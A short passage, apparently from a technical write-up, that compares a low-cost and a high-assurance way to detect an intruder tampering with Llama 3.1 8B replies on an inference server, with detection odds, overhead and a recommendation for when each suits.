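The high-assurance set-up can detect much rarer tampering. If the low-cost test catches one altered reply in ten, an intruder has to alter about 3,000 replies before there is a 95% chance that at least one of them triggers an alarm by itself. Exact matching on 10% of replies reduces that number to 29. It also eliminates false alarms from rounding, so staff can investigate every mismatch.

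Checking 10% of replies adds 2% to 3% to the decoding work. The batch-invariant kernels add far more overhead, and confidential mode slows the server further.

For most operators of Llama 3.1 8B, the low-cost set-up is probably the better choice. The model's weights are public, so nobody needs to steal them, and the most likely problems are bugs and wrong settings that affect many replies. The high-assurance set-up makes sense if customers send confidential prompts, or if an intruder could do serious harm by changing a few dozen replies.
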